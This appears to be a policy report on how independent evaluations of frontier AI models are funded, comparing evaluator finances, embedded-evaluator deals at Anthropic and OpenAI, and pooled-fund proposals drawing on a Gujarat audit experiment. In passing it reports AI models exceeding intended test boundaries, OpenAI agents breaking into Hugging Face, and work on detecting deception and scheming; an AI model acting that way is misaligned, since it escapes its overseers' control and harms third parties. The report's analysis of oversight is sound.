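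The PCAOB adopted this budget itself in December 2025, and the SEC approved it the next month. But Thomson Reuters attributes the cuts to pressure from the SEC. In *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, SEC chairman Atkins (2026) called the budget "an initial step in refocusing the PCAOB on its core mission". According to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026), he also said that the fee works like a tax on public companies and that budget oversight is a crucial check on the PCAOB's authority over audit firms.

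Atkins has a point, since a body that can bill thousands of companies should answer to someone. Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026* reports that the PCAOB's acting chair, George Botic, called the board a cost-effective means of protecting investors but agreed that it must be a good steward of the money. The PCAOB is also expensive. Staff costs account for $272.9 million of its budget, or roughly $330,000 per employee, though it has to compete with audit firms for staff.

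Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor at Hofstra University, told CFO Dive that the cuts could leave the PCAOB inspecting fewer audits and struggling to match private-sector pay. He thought the SEC wanted FASB to do more with less, but wanted the PCAOB to "do less with less". It is too early to know whether inspections will suffer, but the cut shows how exposed a body with a single compulsory source of income can be. The international board lost less than 1 per cent of its budget when Enron failed to pay, whereas the PCAOB's budget fell by 9.4 per cent, or 37.6 million dollars, in one year with the approval of a single agency.

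## Frontier AI evaluators: who pays today and which benefits reach rivals

No levy funds the independent evaluation of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Their developers mostly decide for themselves whether to give outside evaluators access. Some evaluators rely on donations, while others charge developers, raise capital from investors or are part of a government.

An evaluator may test a model, for instance to see whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, or review the developer's safety practices. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads a non-profit that campaigns for licensed AI verifiers, estimates that a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work. Many specialise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives three examples, which are Apollo Research, which mainly tests for deception; Transluce,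 which examines the inner workings of models; and SecureBio, which assesses biological risks.

### Who funds the evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. Nearly all its money comes from donors, including foundations, pooled philanthropic funds, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute. It also earns a little from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

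In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about 71 million dollars in six months. CNBC (2026) reports that METR received 13.6 million dollars in contributions in 2024 and has fewer than 50 full-time staff. The two funding figures are not quite comparable, because a commitment can cover several years. In October 2024, for example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about 17 million dollars from a single funding initiative, more than the total contributions METR received that year.

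METR takes no money from AI companies, but they give it free access to their models and large numbers of free tokens, the units of text that developers normally charge for. It now also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In an older appeal for funds, METR said it would accept donations from employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as such donations made up less than half of its funding.

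Epoch AI, a non-profit that builds tests such as the FrontierMath set of mathematics problems, accepts both donations and money from AI developers. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts of 70,000 dollars or more. The stated amounts add up to about 50 million dollars since 2022, and roughly 96 per cent of that came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to an *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz and is by far the biggest funder of AI safety work. Epoch AI has also worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and aims to charge its partners at least what an industry consultant would.

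Income from a few large donors can vary widely from year to year. itbb's *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that revenue at Redwood Research, another non-profit, fell from 10 million dollars in 2023 to 22,060 dollars in 2024. The earlier money may have been meant to last several years, since Redwood spent only 2.9 million dollars in 2024 and still had reserves.

Commercial evaluators can raise money from investors instead. Vals AI, a start-up that tests how well models perform industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. Its investors will eventually want customers to pay. Those customers could be businesses choosing between AI models, in which case the users of its evaluations would fund them. If the customers are developers, Vals will be paid by the companies it evaluates, which is the same conflict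 of interest that credit-rating agencies have.

Governments also test models at taxpayers' expense, through bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. In 2024 several governments formed a network to coordinate their evaluations and run joint tests.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access to internal systems much like an employee's.

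Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. According to Reuters, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR accepts no fee, so its donors pay for its side of the work, and Anthropic provides the facilities. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

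Anthropic does pay another embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said it was funding this work directly because it was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. NPR points out that Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to companies under a separate business relationship. A harsh report could therefore cost Accenture more than the evaluation fee.

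A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded evaluators. METR again works without a fee, but it is less clear who pays for the other three. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine and mentions no fees. OpenAI generally offers every outside assessor payment, free use of its models, or both, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Some decline, and OpenAI says payment never depends on the results. The contract excerpts it published make the terms of the agreement confidential, which may be one reason evaluators' fees seldom become public.

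The four arrangements differ a good deal. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Goodfire, which makes tools for analysing what happens inside a model, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers but will publish some findings. The newsletter thezvi says Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than 5 billion dollars and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but its owners still have reason to stay on good terms with a company that might make another offer.

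### A count of 519 evaluations

Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, describing how they tested it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, traced every evaluation cited in 75 of these cards to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 per cent were internal, which leaves about 166 by outsiders, or just over two per card.

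The same few outside evaluators appear in the cards of several developers, and some receive money from developers they help evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provides most of the funding. The researchers compared this concentration with what they would expect if funding were allocated by chance, and found it significantly greater. An evaluator with one dominant donor is vulnerable in much the same way as the American audit inspectors, whose budget a single agency could cut.

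Evaluators and funders don't disclose everything, so the researchers could map only the disclosed part of the network, and they call their work preliminary. Their count gives a quick test the same weight as a review that took months. It also covers only system cards, so it misses work that evaluators publish separately, such as METR's May 2026 report on four developers. The finding that developers do most of the testing themselves probably holds, but the 68 per cent figure doesn't measure their share of the effort or the cost.

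### What the tested developer keeps

METR's May report shows how one project can produce both private and shared benefits. METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed confidential information about how the companies used them. According to METR, each company received a private report. METR also published a report on all four. The companies could approve the use of confidential evidence in the public report but had no editorial control over it.

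A developer can use the private report to find and fix its weaknesses before a rival learns of them. Outside testing can also improve a developer's standing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its varied work with external testers. A developer can also cite an outside assessment as evidence that it has kept a promise, as OpenAI did with its commitments under September's White House accord.

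Rivals share most of the other benefits. METR released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of evaluations, as described in its *Progress Report* (2026). Anyone can now use Hawk, and at least one government unit does. Developers give away methods too. In May, OpenAI published its advice on designing evaluations as *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), and any competitor can follow it.

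Evaluators' staff also learn on the job. One METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and METR's *Updates* lists a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI seven months later. Confidentiality agreements stop METR from telling OpenAI what it saw at Anthropic, but its staff can still use the skills they gained there. Anthropic's engineers therefore spent time helping to train people who later assessed a competitor.

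Lessons from accidents are at least as useful to rivals. In August OpenAI (2026) described incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of tests run by two outside partners. ITPro traces incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to faulty test configurations at one testing firm, Irregular. When three competitors use the same tester, discovering a mistake in one company's tests is likely to help the other two.

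Public trust is the hardest benefit to classify as shared or private. If outsiders judge all AI developers together, as they judged chemical companies after Bhopal, every developer benefits when one submits to testing. But the Future of Life Institute grades companies one by one, and in its latest index xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades while Anthropic came top. AI developers are also well known, unlike most chemical firms, so their reputations are probably less closely tied, though a serious disaster could still bring laws that affect them all. The less developers share a reputation, the more of the benefit a well-tested one keeps, and the less reason it has to wait for others to pay.

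### Benchmarks wear out

Of these benefits, reusable tests best fit the definition of a public good. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain why paying for them once is not enough. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. They treat a model's score as its true quality plus systematic bias and random noise. The noise has a variance of σ²/B², where B measures how well the questions still distinguish between the best models, so halving B quadruples the variance.

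B falls as models improve, because a question that every leading model gets right no longer separates them. It also falls when questions leak into training data. The most informative questions are about as hard as the best models can answer, so evaluators need harder ones for each new generation of models. Fewer experts can write these, and the cost of replacing a question rises faster and faster.

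Whoever pays for a benchmark gets only a fraction of its value to society. Esposito and Zhang call this fraction α. If a yearly budget of I million dollars for new questions produced 20√I million dollars of value, the best budget for society would be 100 million dollars, because each additional million would produce less than a million in value. A developer that captures a quarter of the value would spend only 6.25 million, a sixteenth of that budget.

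These figures are invented, and Esposito and Zhang do not estimate α. Their data come from micro1, a company that supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation. People doing the hardest quarter of tasks there earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than those doing the easiest quarter. This difference supports the claim that good question writers are scarce, but it doesn't show how much developers free-ride.

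Esposito and Zhang recommend that a benchmark's owner keep the current questions secret but publish how it writes and checks them. An evaluator that hides only the questions might still convince people if outsiders can inspect its procedure. It could then refuse to test developers that didn't contribute, which would make the benchmark a club good, though anyone could still read the published scores for free.

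Developers already pay for some shared tests. OpenAI paid Epoch to develop FrontierMath, which its competitors can now use to demonstrate their own models' abilities. One possible reason, based on Esposito and Zhang's model, is that companies gain from steering benchmarks towards what their AI models do well. A developer that expects to excel at mathematics has much more to gain from a hard public test of mathematics than from one of deception, so its willingness to pay for a mathematics test is weak evidence that it would pay for a deception test.

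### Does free riding explain developers' reluctance?

Free riding is only one reason a developer might hold back from independent evaluation. The developer might also fear an embarrassing report, the loss of trade secrets or a delayed launch, or think that its money would make the evaluator look bought. Developers would behave differently depending on the reason.

| Main obstacle | What developers should do if it is the main one |
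|---|---|
| Free riding | Welcome evaluators that somebody else pays for, and accept a rule that makes all rivals contribute |
| Fear of bad findings | Restrict what evaluators may examine and publish, even when the evaluation is free |
| Fear of leaks | Withhold technical details, but allow criticism that reveals none |
| Fear of delay | Keep tests before a launch short, but tolerate long reviews that hold nothing up |
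| Worry about tainted independence | Be willing to pay, but find that evaluators refuse, and favour a common fund or public money |

Free riding is unlikely to block evaluation entirely here, because only a handful of companies develop frontier models and evaluation costs them very little. Leading developers have raised tens of billions of dollars. One that had raised $20 billion could match six months of donor pledges to METR with less than 0.5% of that money. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire at a reported price of about 70 times those pledges. By Olson's reasoning, a single developer would pay the full cost of better evaluation if it were worth more than that to the developer, whatever its rivals did.

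Developers pay outside evaluators. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, Anthropic pays Faculty, and several developers have hired Epoch. Anthropic also offered to fund outsiders to develop new evaluations, according to The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools*, though it was unclear at first how the company would share the results with the rest of the industry.

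The best evidence against free riding is how developers treat evaluators that charge no fee. METR charged nothing for its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the results (METR, 2026). A developer that only wanted to save money would have little reason to restrict a free evaluator.

Free riding may still affect developers' in-kind contributions. Computing power is expensive, and engineers who help an evaluator have less time to work on the product. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, researchers complain that they often share one connection to a model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. A developer that gave evaluators more computing power would pay the whole cost, while its rivals would also benefit from any resulting improvement in test methods.

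Sharing benefits with rivals could also explain why some of the hardest tests don't exist. Someone asked EquiStamp, a commercial evaluator, for a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. When he raised this with one frontier developer, it told him that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. A set of 50 flaws would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, which a large developer could easily afford, but its competitors might use the finished test too. This is one evaluator's account, and the developer may also not have wanted to publicise what its model could do.

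#### Bad findings and trade secrets

Some of OpenAI's terms appear to protect it against bad publicity. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which staff the evaluators can talk to and, in many cases, approves the members of their teams. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's review will be narrower than METR proposed.

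OpenAI also dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026. Two of them said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Without knowing what they shared, outsiders can't tell whether the company was worried about being embarrassed or about secrets getting out.

But developers have accepted some unflattering reports. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusions, and criticised the survey Anthropic had relied on. Anthropic kept working with METR and gave it far more access in October. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information, but may not ask for cuts just because a finding is unfavourable. Fear of criticism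 therefore doesn't seem decisive at these two companies, though they may be among the developers with least to fear from it.

Fear of leaks fits several details of Anthropic's arrangement with METR better than fear of criticism does. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models from METR. It can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. A developer mainly worried about criticism would be unlikely to agree to these terms. The worry about leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed that earlier in 2026 attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

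The two motives are often impossible to separate. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be needed to assess a model's risks. A developer that removes details of how it trained a model may be hiding its methods from competitors, a safety problem from the public, or both. OpenAI required its communications staff to approve METR's post, which suggests that it was concerned about its reputation, since a lawyer or an engineer could have checked for secrets.

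#### Delay and independence

The fear of delay explains the shortest tests. SecureBio disclosed that it agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but received four, NPR reported. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, according to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

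OpenAI gives evaluators much more time when no launch is waiting. Apollo has four months, and Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with another assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. Companies racing to release products would be expected to allow less time before a launch. Free riding doesn't explain the difference, because a test takes roughly the same amount of the developer's staff time before a launch as after it.

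Concern about evaluators' independence best explains who pays whom. OpenAI offers to pay METR, which refuses the money. Anthropic pays Faculty but would prefer pooled or government funding in the long run. A free rider might also want pooled funding, because its rivals would have to share the cost, but it would have no reason to start paying Faculty on its own while those rivals waited.

Free riding therefore looks like a secondary problem for the evaluation of individual developers. It matters more for tests that lose their usefulness over time and for work on risks shared across companies, where one developer's money would buy something that all of them could use. The evidence comes mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI. Other developers may well be content to benefit from the public confidence that these two help to create. Free riding would explain their absence from these arrangements, but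 so would fear of bad findings.

### Donors' money and crowding out

Donors may have made it easier for developers not to pay, because gifts can displace firms' own contributions in the same way as the government grants that Bergstrom, Blume and Varian analysed.

Suppose that developers would together spend 50 million dollars a year on shared testing if nobody else did. If donors give 30 million, the developers can cut their own spending to 20 million, and the total stays the same. If donors give 60 million, the developers pay nothing and the total rises to 60 million, so only the last 10 million of the gift adds to the budget. (In practice, developers might spend a little of what they save on more testing, which would make the displacement less than complete.)

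There is little sign that donations are crowding out developers' fees in METR's case. METR would refuse the developers' money anyway, and donations allow it to do so. OpenAI's offer to pay every assessor is also evidence against crowding out, since a company relying on donors would have no reason to offer money to evaluators that donors already support.

Anthropic's arrangements are more ambiguous. It pays Accenture, a commercial firm that no donor would support, while CNBC reported in October that METR and other non-profits planned to use their own money to try out parts of embedded evaluation. Crowding out would produce this pattern, but so would the non-profits' concern for their independence. A better test would be whether developers gave less to evaluators that accepted both donations and developer payments after a large donation arrived. Epoch accepts both and received $22.7 million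 from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, but it is too early to see whether its work for developers will change.

Donors also can't replace the most valuable thing developers contribute, which is access to unreleased models. However much money METR raises, only OpenAI can give it early access to an OpenAI model.

### METR's refusal of payment, and its critics

METR gives two main reasons for refusing developers' money. Part of its job is to judge developers' arguments that their models are safe, and readers are more likely to trust its judgement if the developer hasn't paid for it. Donations also let METR choose the research it thinks most important, whereas a client would expect it to answer the client's questions. METR did not charge OpenAI for investigating the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

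The policy is expensive. METR explained to potential donors that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models, so METR needs researchers whom the developers would also like to hire. It has to compete with salaries at some of the world's richest companies while refusing those companies' money. METR described recruiting as its main constraint and said that fundraising limited recruiting.

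Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest but leaves several others. METR has disclosed that its free use of AI products and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers. It shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise and no such ties can be hard to find.

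Free tokens are also worth money. If a developer withdrew them, METR would have to raise more money to buy tokens or do less testing. The donations METR receives give it some protection, since it could use them to pay for models that are sold publicly.

It has no such protection against losing access to unreleased models. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because developers give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Anthropic's new rules could add to this pressure on other evaluators. The rules set three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication after its current review. An evaluator that hopes to move up a tier has some reason to please Anthropic, even if it never receives a fee.

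METR published harsh criticism of Anthropic's risk report and later received more access, but this is only one case, at a company that had publicly committed itself to outside scrutiny. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need to know whether companies will stop hiring them after an unfavourable report.

Evaluators set up the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to try to strengthen their position by agreeing on shared terms. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) summarises the forum's standard, whose minimum conditions cover access to models, payment that depends on results, and when evaluators should withdraw because of a conflict of interest. The standard led to public disclosure that SecureBio had only four days with Astra, but it did not get SecureBio more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a non-profit,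 told NPR that developers "have all the bargaining power" and that only the law could change this, by requiring outside evaluations and setting how extensive they must be.

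## A common fund that chooses and pays the assessors

Several AI developers would pay into a common fund, and its administrator would choose and pay the assessors who evaluate the developers. An assessor could then report bad news without losing a client. The best evidence on whether this arrangement makes assessors more honest comes from a field experiment on factory pollution in India.

### Assigned auditors in Gujarat

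Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year to measure pollutants in the factory's waste water and boiler smoke. The report goes to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which can close a factory or order its electricity cut off.

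The rules for auditors were strict on paper. Each audit team had to be recertified every two years and could audit at most 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably making up readings.

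In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tried a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They studied 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For two years, 240 of them kept hiring their own auditors while the other 233 came under a new system.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then visited unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically ten days after the audit. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000, which kept the average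 at 45,000.

Where factories chose their own auditors, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. Assigned auditors did this 80 per cent less often, in about 6 per cent of audits. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully at the factories assigned to it than at those that had hired it, so better auditors can't explain the difference.

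About six months after the last audits, pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower at factories with assigned auditors than at those in the comparison group. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the gap, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings. They think the extreme readings are genuine, because those factories had long records of violations.

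Only the dirtiest factories cleaned up, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because an honest audit gave a factory reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on it. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 per cent of cases. It did so in under 10 per cent of cases when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit.

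The researchers also sent extra government inspectors to some factories, raising inspections from about two to about four a year. The preliminary results in Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, show more citations for violations but no significant fall in pollution. The extra inspections had less effect on pollution than changing the auditors' working terms, although the inspectors and auditors had different powers.

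### What the pool itself contributed

Every factory under the new system got an assigned auditor, a flat fee paid from the pool and the chance of a repeat reading, so the experiment can't separate the effect of pooling from that of the other changes. Isolating it would have required another group of factories with assigned auditors, the same fee and the same repeat readings, but with each factory paying its own auditor. That arrangement resembles the ratings board Senator Franken proposed, under which issuers would have kept paying a rating agency but no longer chosen it.

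Duflo and colleagues argue that random assignment, higher fees and repeat readings each depended on the others. Without repeat readings, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a bribe. Repeat readings would be a weak incentive if factories still hired their own auditors, because auditors known for leniency would win business. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements.

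There is also some evidence on individual parts of the scheme, though it doesn't come from random assignment. Auditors' reported readings rose sharply at the start of the second year, just as their pay began to depend on accuracy. At factories that still chose their own auditors, audit firms reported more accurately after a recent repeat reading, perhaps because they realised that readings could be repeated there too. Both findings are about checking auditors and rewarding accuracy, which an administrator could do with or without a common fund.

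Paying auditors from a common fund probably matters less than taking the choice of auditor away from the factory. A factory that can't dismiss its auditor has little influence over it, even if the factory pays the fee itself, provided the fee is fixed and the factory has to pay it on time. A common fund makes it easier to guarantee those conditions.

The pool in Gujarat also differed from a levy or a club because the researchers raised the money themselves. The factories paid nothing into it, so the experiment did not have to overcome free riding. It is doubtful that they would have paid, since the fee was nearly twice what factories normally spent on an audit and bought a stricter one. In a typical year, about 30 per cent of the factories in the sample filed no audit, some because they denied that the rule applied to them.

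Duflo and colleagues roughly estimate that the new system cost about 1,300 dollars per factory, including what factories spent on cutting pollution, and produced a benefit of about 7,300 dollars. They call these figures far from definitive. The benefit was cleaner air and water for the public, so no factory had a reason of its own to pay for the system. The experiment also lasted only two years, and with more time the people repeating the readings might have started colluding with the auditors.

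### The AI Safety Fund

Frontier AI developers already have a common fund, but it has a different purpose. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* gives the initial sum as over 10 million dollars, which came from the four companies and four donors: Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt, and the Packard and McGovern foundations.

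OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) added that the founders expected other partners to contribute as well. More than two years later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* still put the fund at over 10 million dollars, so any later gifts were probably small. If the four companies had given the whole 10 million in equal shares, each would have paid 2.5 million.

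The fund pays for research. The first grants, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, went to invited researchers working on new ways to evaluate frontier models. The next round, announced in December 2025, gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients chosen from over 100 proposals. Apollo Research got a grant to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and SecureBio got one for tests of whether agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. Other grants went to universities, including one for a tool that detects dangerous engineered proteins.

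None of these projects was commissioned to decide whether a contributor's new model is safe to release. The fund's rules also limited grants to research on models already in use, so an evaluator could use the fund's money to study a contributor's model only after its launch, when a bad finding could no longer delay the launch.

New test methods are a public good, so the fund is evidence that rival developers will sometimes pay for one together, but also that they won't pay much. The fund's total, including donors' money, is about a seventh of what METR alone raised in commitments in six months of 2026.

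The fund has become less independent of its contributors. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran it at first, advised by a committee that included experts from AI companies. The AI Safety Fund's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024), a call for research proposals, said that criticism of the funders would not rule out a grant. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the remaining money will go to narrowly defined research projects, which suggests the fund is winding down.

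An industry body would be a poor choice to pick the people who judge its own members' models. It can hand out research grants without much harm, since a researcher who is turned down can apply elsewhere.

### Three proposals for AI

Three proposals go further and would have a common administrator choose the assessor. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that the Forum start an AI Assessment Fund, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund. An independent non-profit would run the Assessment Fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

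The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body instead. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to developers, and an opt-in industry fee would pay for the work. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. They therefore want the government to oversee private auditors, who would make the technical judgements.

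Kalkar and colleagues want a law requiring AI developers to pay into a common fund. A separately governed administrator would use the fund to hire independent verification organisations. These are outside assessors that an oversight body, inside or outside government, has approved to check AI systems. Neither these organisations nor the developers would have any say in running the fund.

| | AI Assessment Fund | Federal clearinghouse | Compulsory fund |
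|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mainly the leading developers, with some help from donors | Developers that opt in | Developers, and later other companies that use AI |
| What sets the amount | A formula, such as 0.05% of AI capital spending | An industry fee structure that accompanies the clearinghouse | A sliding scale based on the work involved, approved by a public body |
| Who picks the assessor | The fund | The clearinghouse | A committee engaged by the fund's administrator |
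| What happens to a refuser | No penalty | It can stay out | Legal action to collect the money |

All three would stop developers from shopping for a lenient assessor, but only the compulsory fund would stop them from avoiding assessment by not joining. A developer that expects bad findings has the most reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme. That might not matter if customers noticed and preferred the developers that had joined, because membership would then be a selective benefit. The organic food label suggests, however, that buyers may not look closely enough to tell an assigned assessor from one the developer chose.

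Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating the assessors working with each company after a set period. Gujarat already had such a rule, but 29 per cent of the ordinary audits were still false. When a factory's three years with one auditor ended, it could pick another lenient one. Rotation would work better if the fund picked the replacement. Koivula and Tlaie also want to punish companies that retaliate against an assessor, but a voluntary fund would have little power to do this, since a company could leave.

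The compulsory fund is the most detailed of the three. Assessors would bid by submitting a plan for the evaluation, and the committee would compare costs only among bids that met its technical and security requirements. A developer could object that an assessor had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but couldn't propose one itself. The fund would pay assessors as they completed agreed stages of the work, however many faults they found.

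Kalkar and colleagues would also set aside some of the money for shared test methods and training, the public goods that firms have least reason to fund themselves. Open grants would distribute this money, and anyone could use the results. A protected reserve would pay for repeat evaluations, which neither the contributors nor the original assessor could veto. Of everything in the three proposals, this reserve is the most similar to Gujarat's repeat readings.

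Repeating an AI evaluation is harder than taking a second sample of waste water. In a report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum explains that a second team may need a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original test, which are often hard to get. Models can also answer the same question differently each time, and assessors have no common technical standards. An administrator that paid for accuracy, as the researchers did in Gujarat, could penalise an assessor for variation in the model's answers.

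Access is a more basic problem. In Gujarat the regulator wrote to each factory to tell it which auditor to use. A voluntary AI fund could choose an assessor and pay it in full, but the developer could still refuse to show the assessor an unreleased model. The Forum's report describes developers as engaging outside assessors at the times and depths the developers expect to be most informative, so the decision remains with them. A fund would need either a contract in which its contributors agreed to provide access as well as money, or a law requiring access.

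Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing arrangements that separate paying from judging. Drug companies have paid fees towards the American drug regulator's reviews since 1992, but the regulator decides whether a drug is safe. Car makers and the United States government jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution and has one committee to commission research and another to review it. Meta put 130 million dollars into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Meta's platforms. Meta can't take that money back, but the board still relies on Meta for more.

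These examples show that money from a regulated industry can pass through an intermediary, but not that the resulting judgements are better than those a firm would have bought directly. Appendix G of *Frontier AI Auditing* cautions that the evidence is thin. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited firm hired its own auditor, so researchers had almost nothing to compare that arrangement with. Their experiment provides fairly strong evidence for assigning and checking assessors, but little evidence about which of the three proposals would raise the money.

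### How much 0.05 per cent would raise

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company pay 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, such as data centres and chips. In July 2025, they put the leading companies' capital spending at between 19 and 100 billion dollars, so each would owe between 9.5 and 50 million dollars a year. They compare this with what large American companies pay their financial auditors.

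Capital spending has since grown so fast that the same rate would raise far more. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, added up the four companies' plans after their first-quarter results. A rate of 0.05 per cent would raise 362.5 million dollars from that total, or about 91 million per company on average. Amazon would pay 110 million if it spends the amount reported in Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026).

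A fund of 362.5 million dollars would be almost exactly the size of the PCAOB's 2026 budget. The PCAOB has more than 800 staff, while METR has fewer than 50. The fund would probably run out of qualified assessors long before it ran out of money, so it might do best to spend heavily on training at first.

The true figure would be lower, because total capital spending overstates the base. Amazon also builds warehouses, and many of cloud companies' data centres will run other businesses' software. If only a third of Amazon's spending went on developing general-purpose AI, it would owe about 37 million dollars. Amazon would be best placed to work out that share, but would also have a reason to understate it. The levy for accounting oversight avoids this problem by using companies' market value, which anyone can look up.

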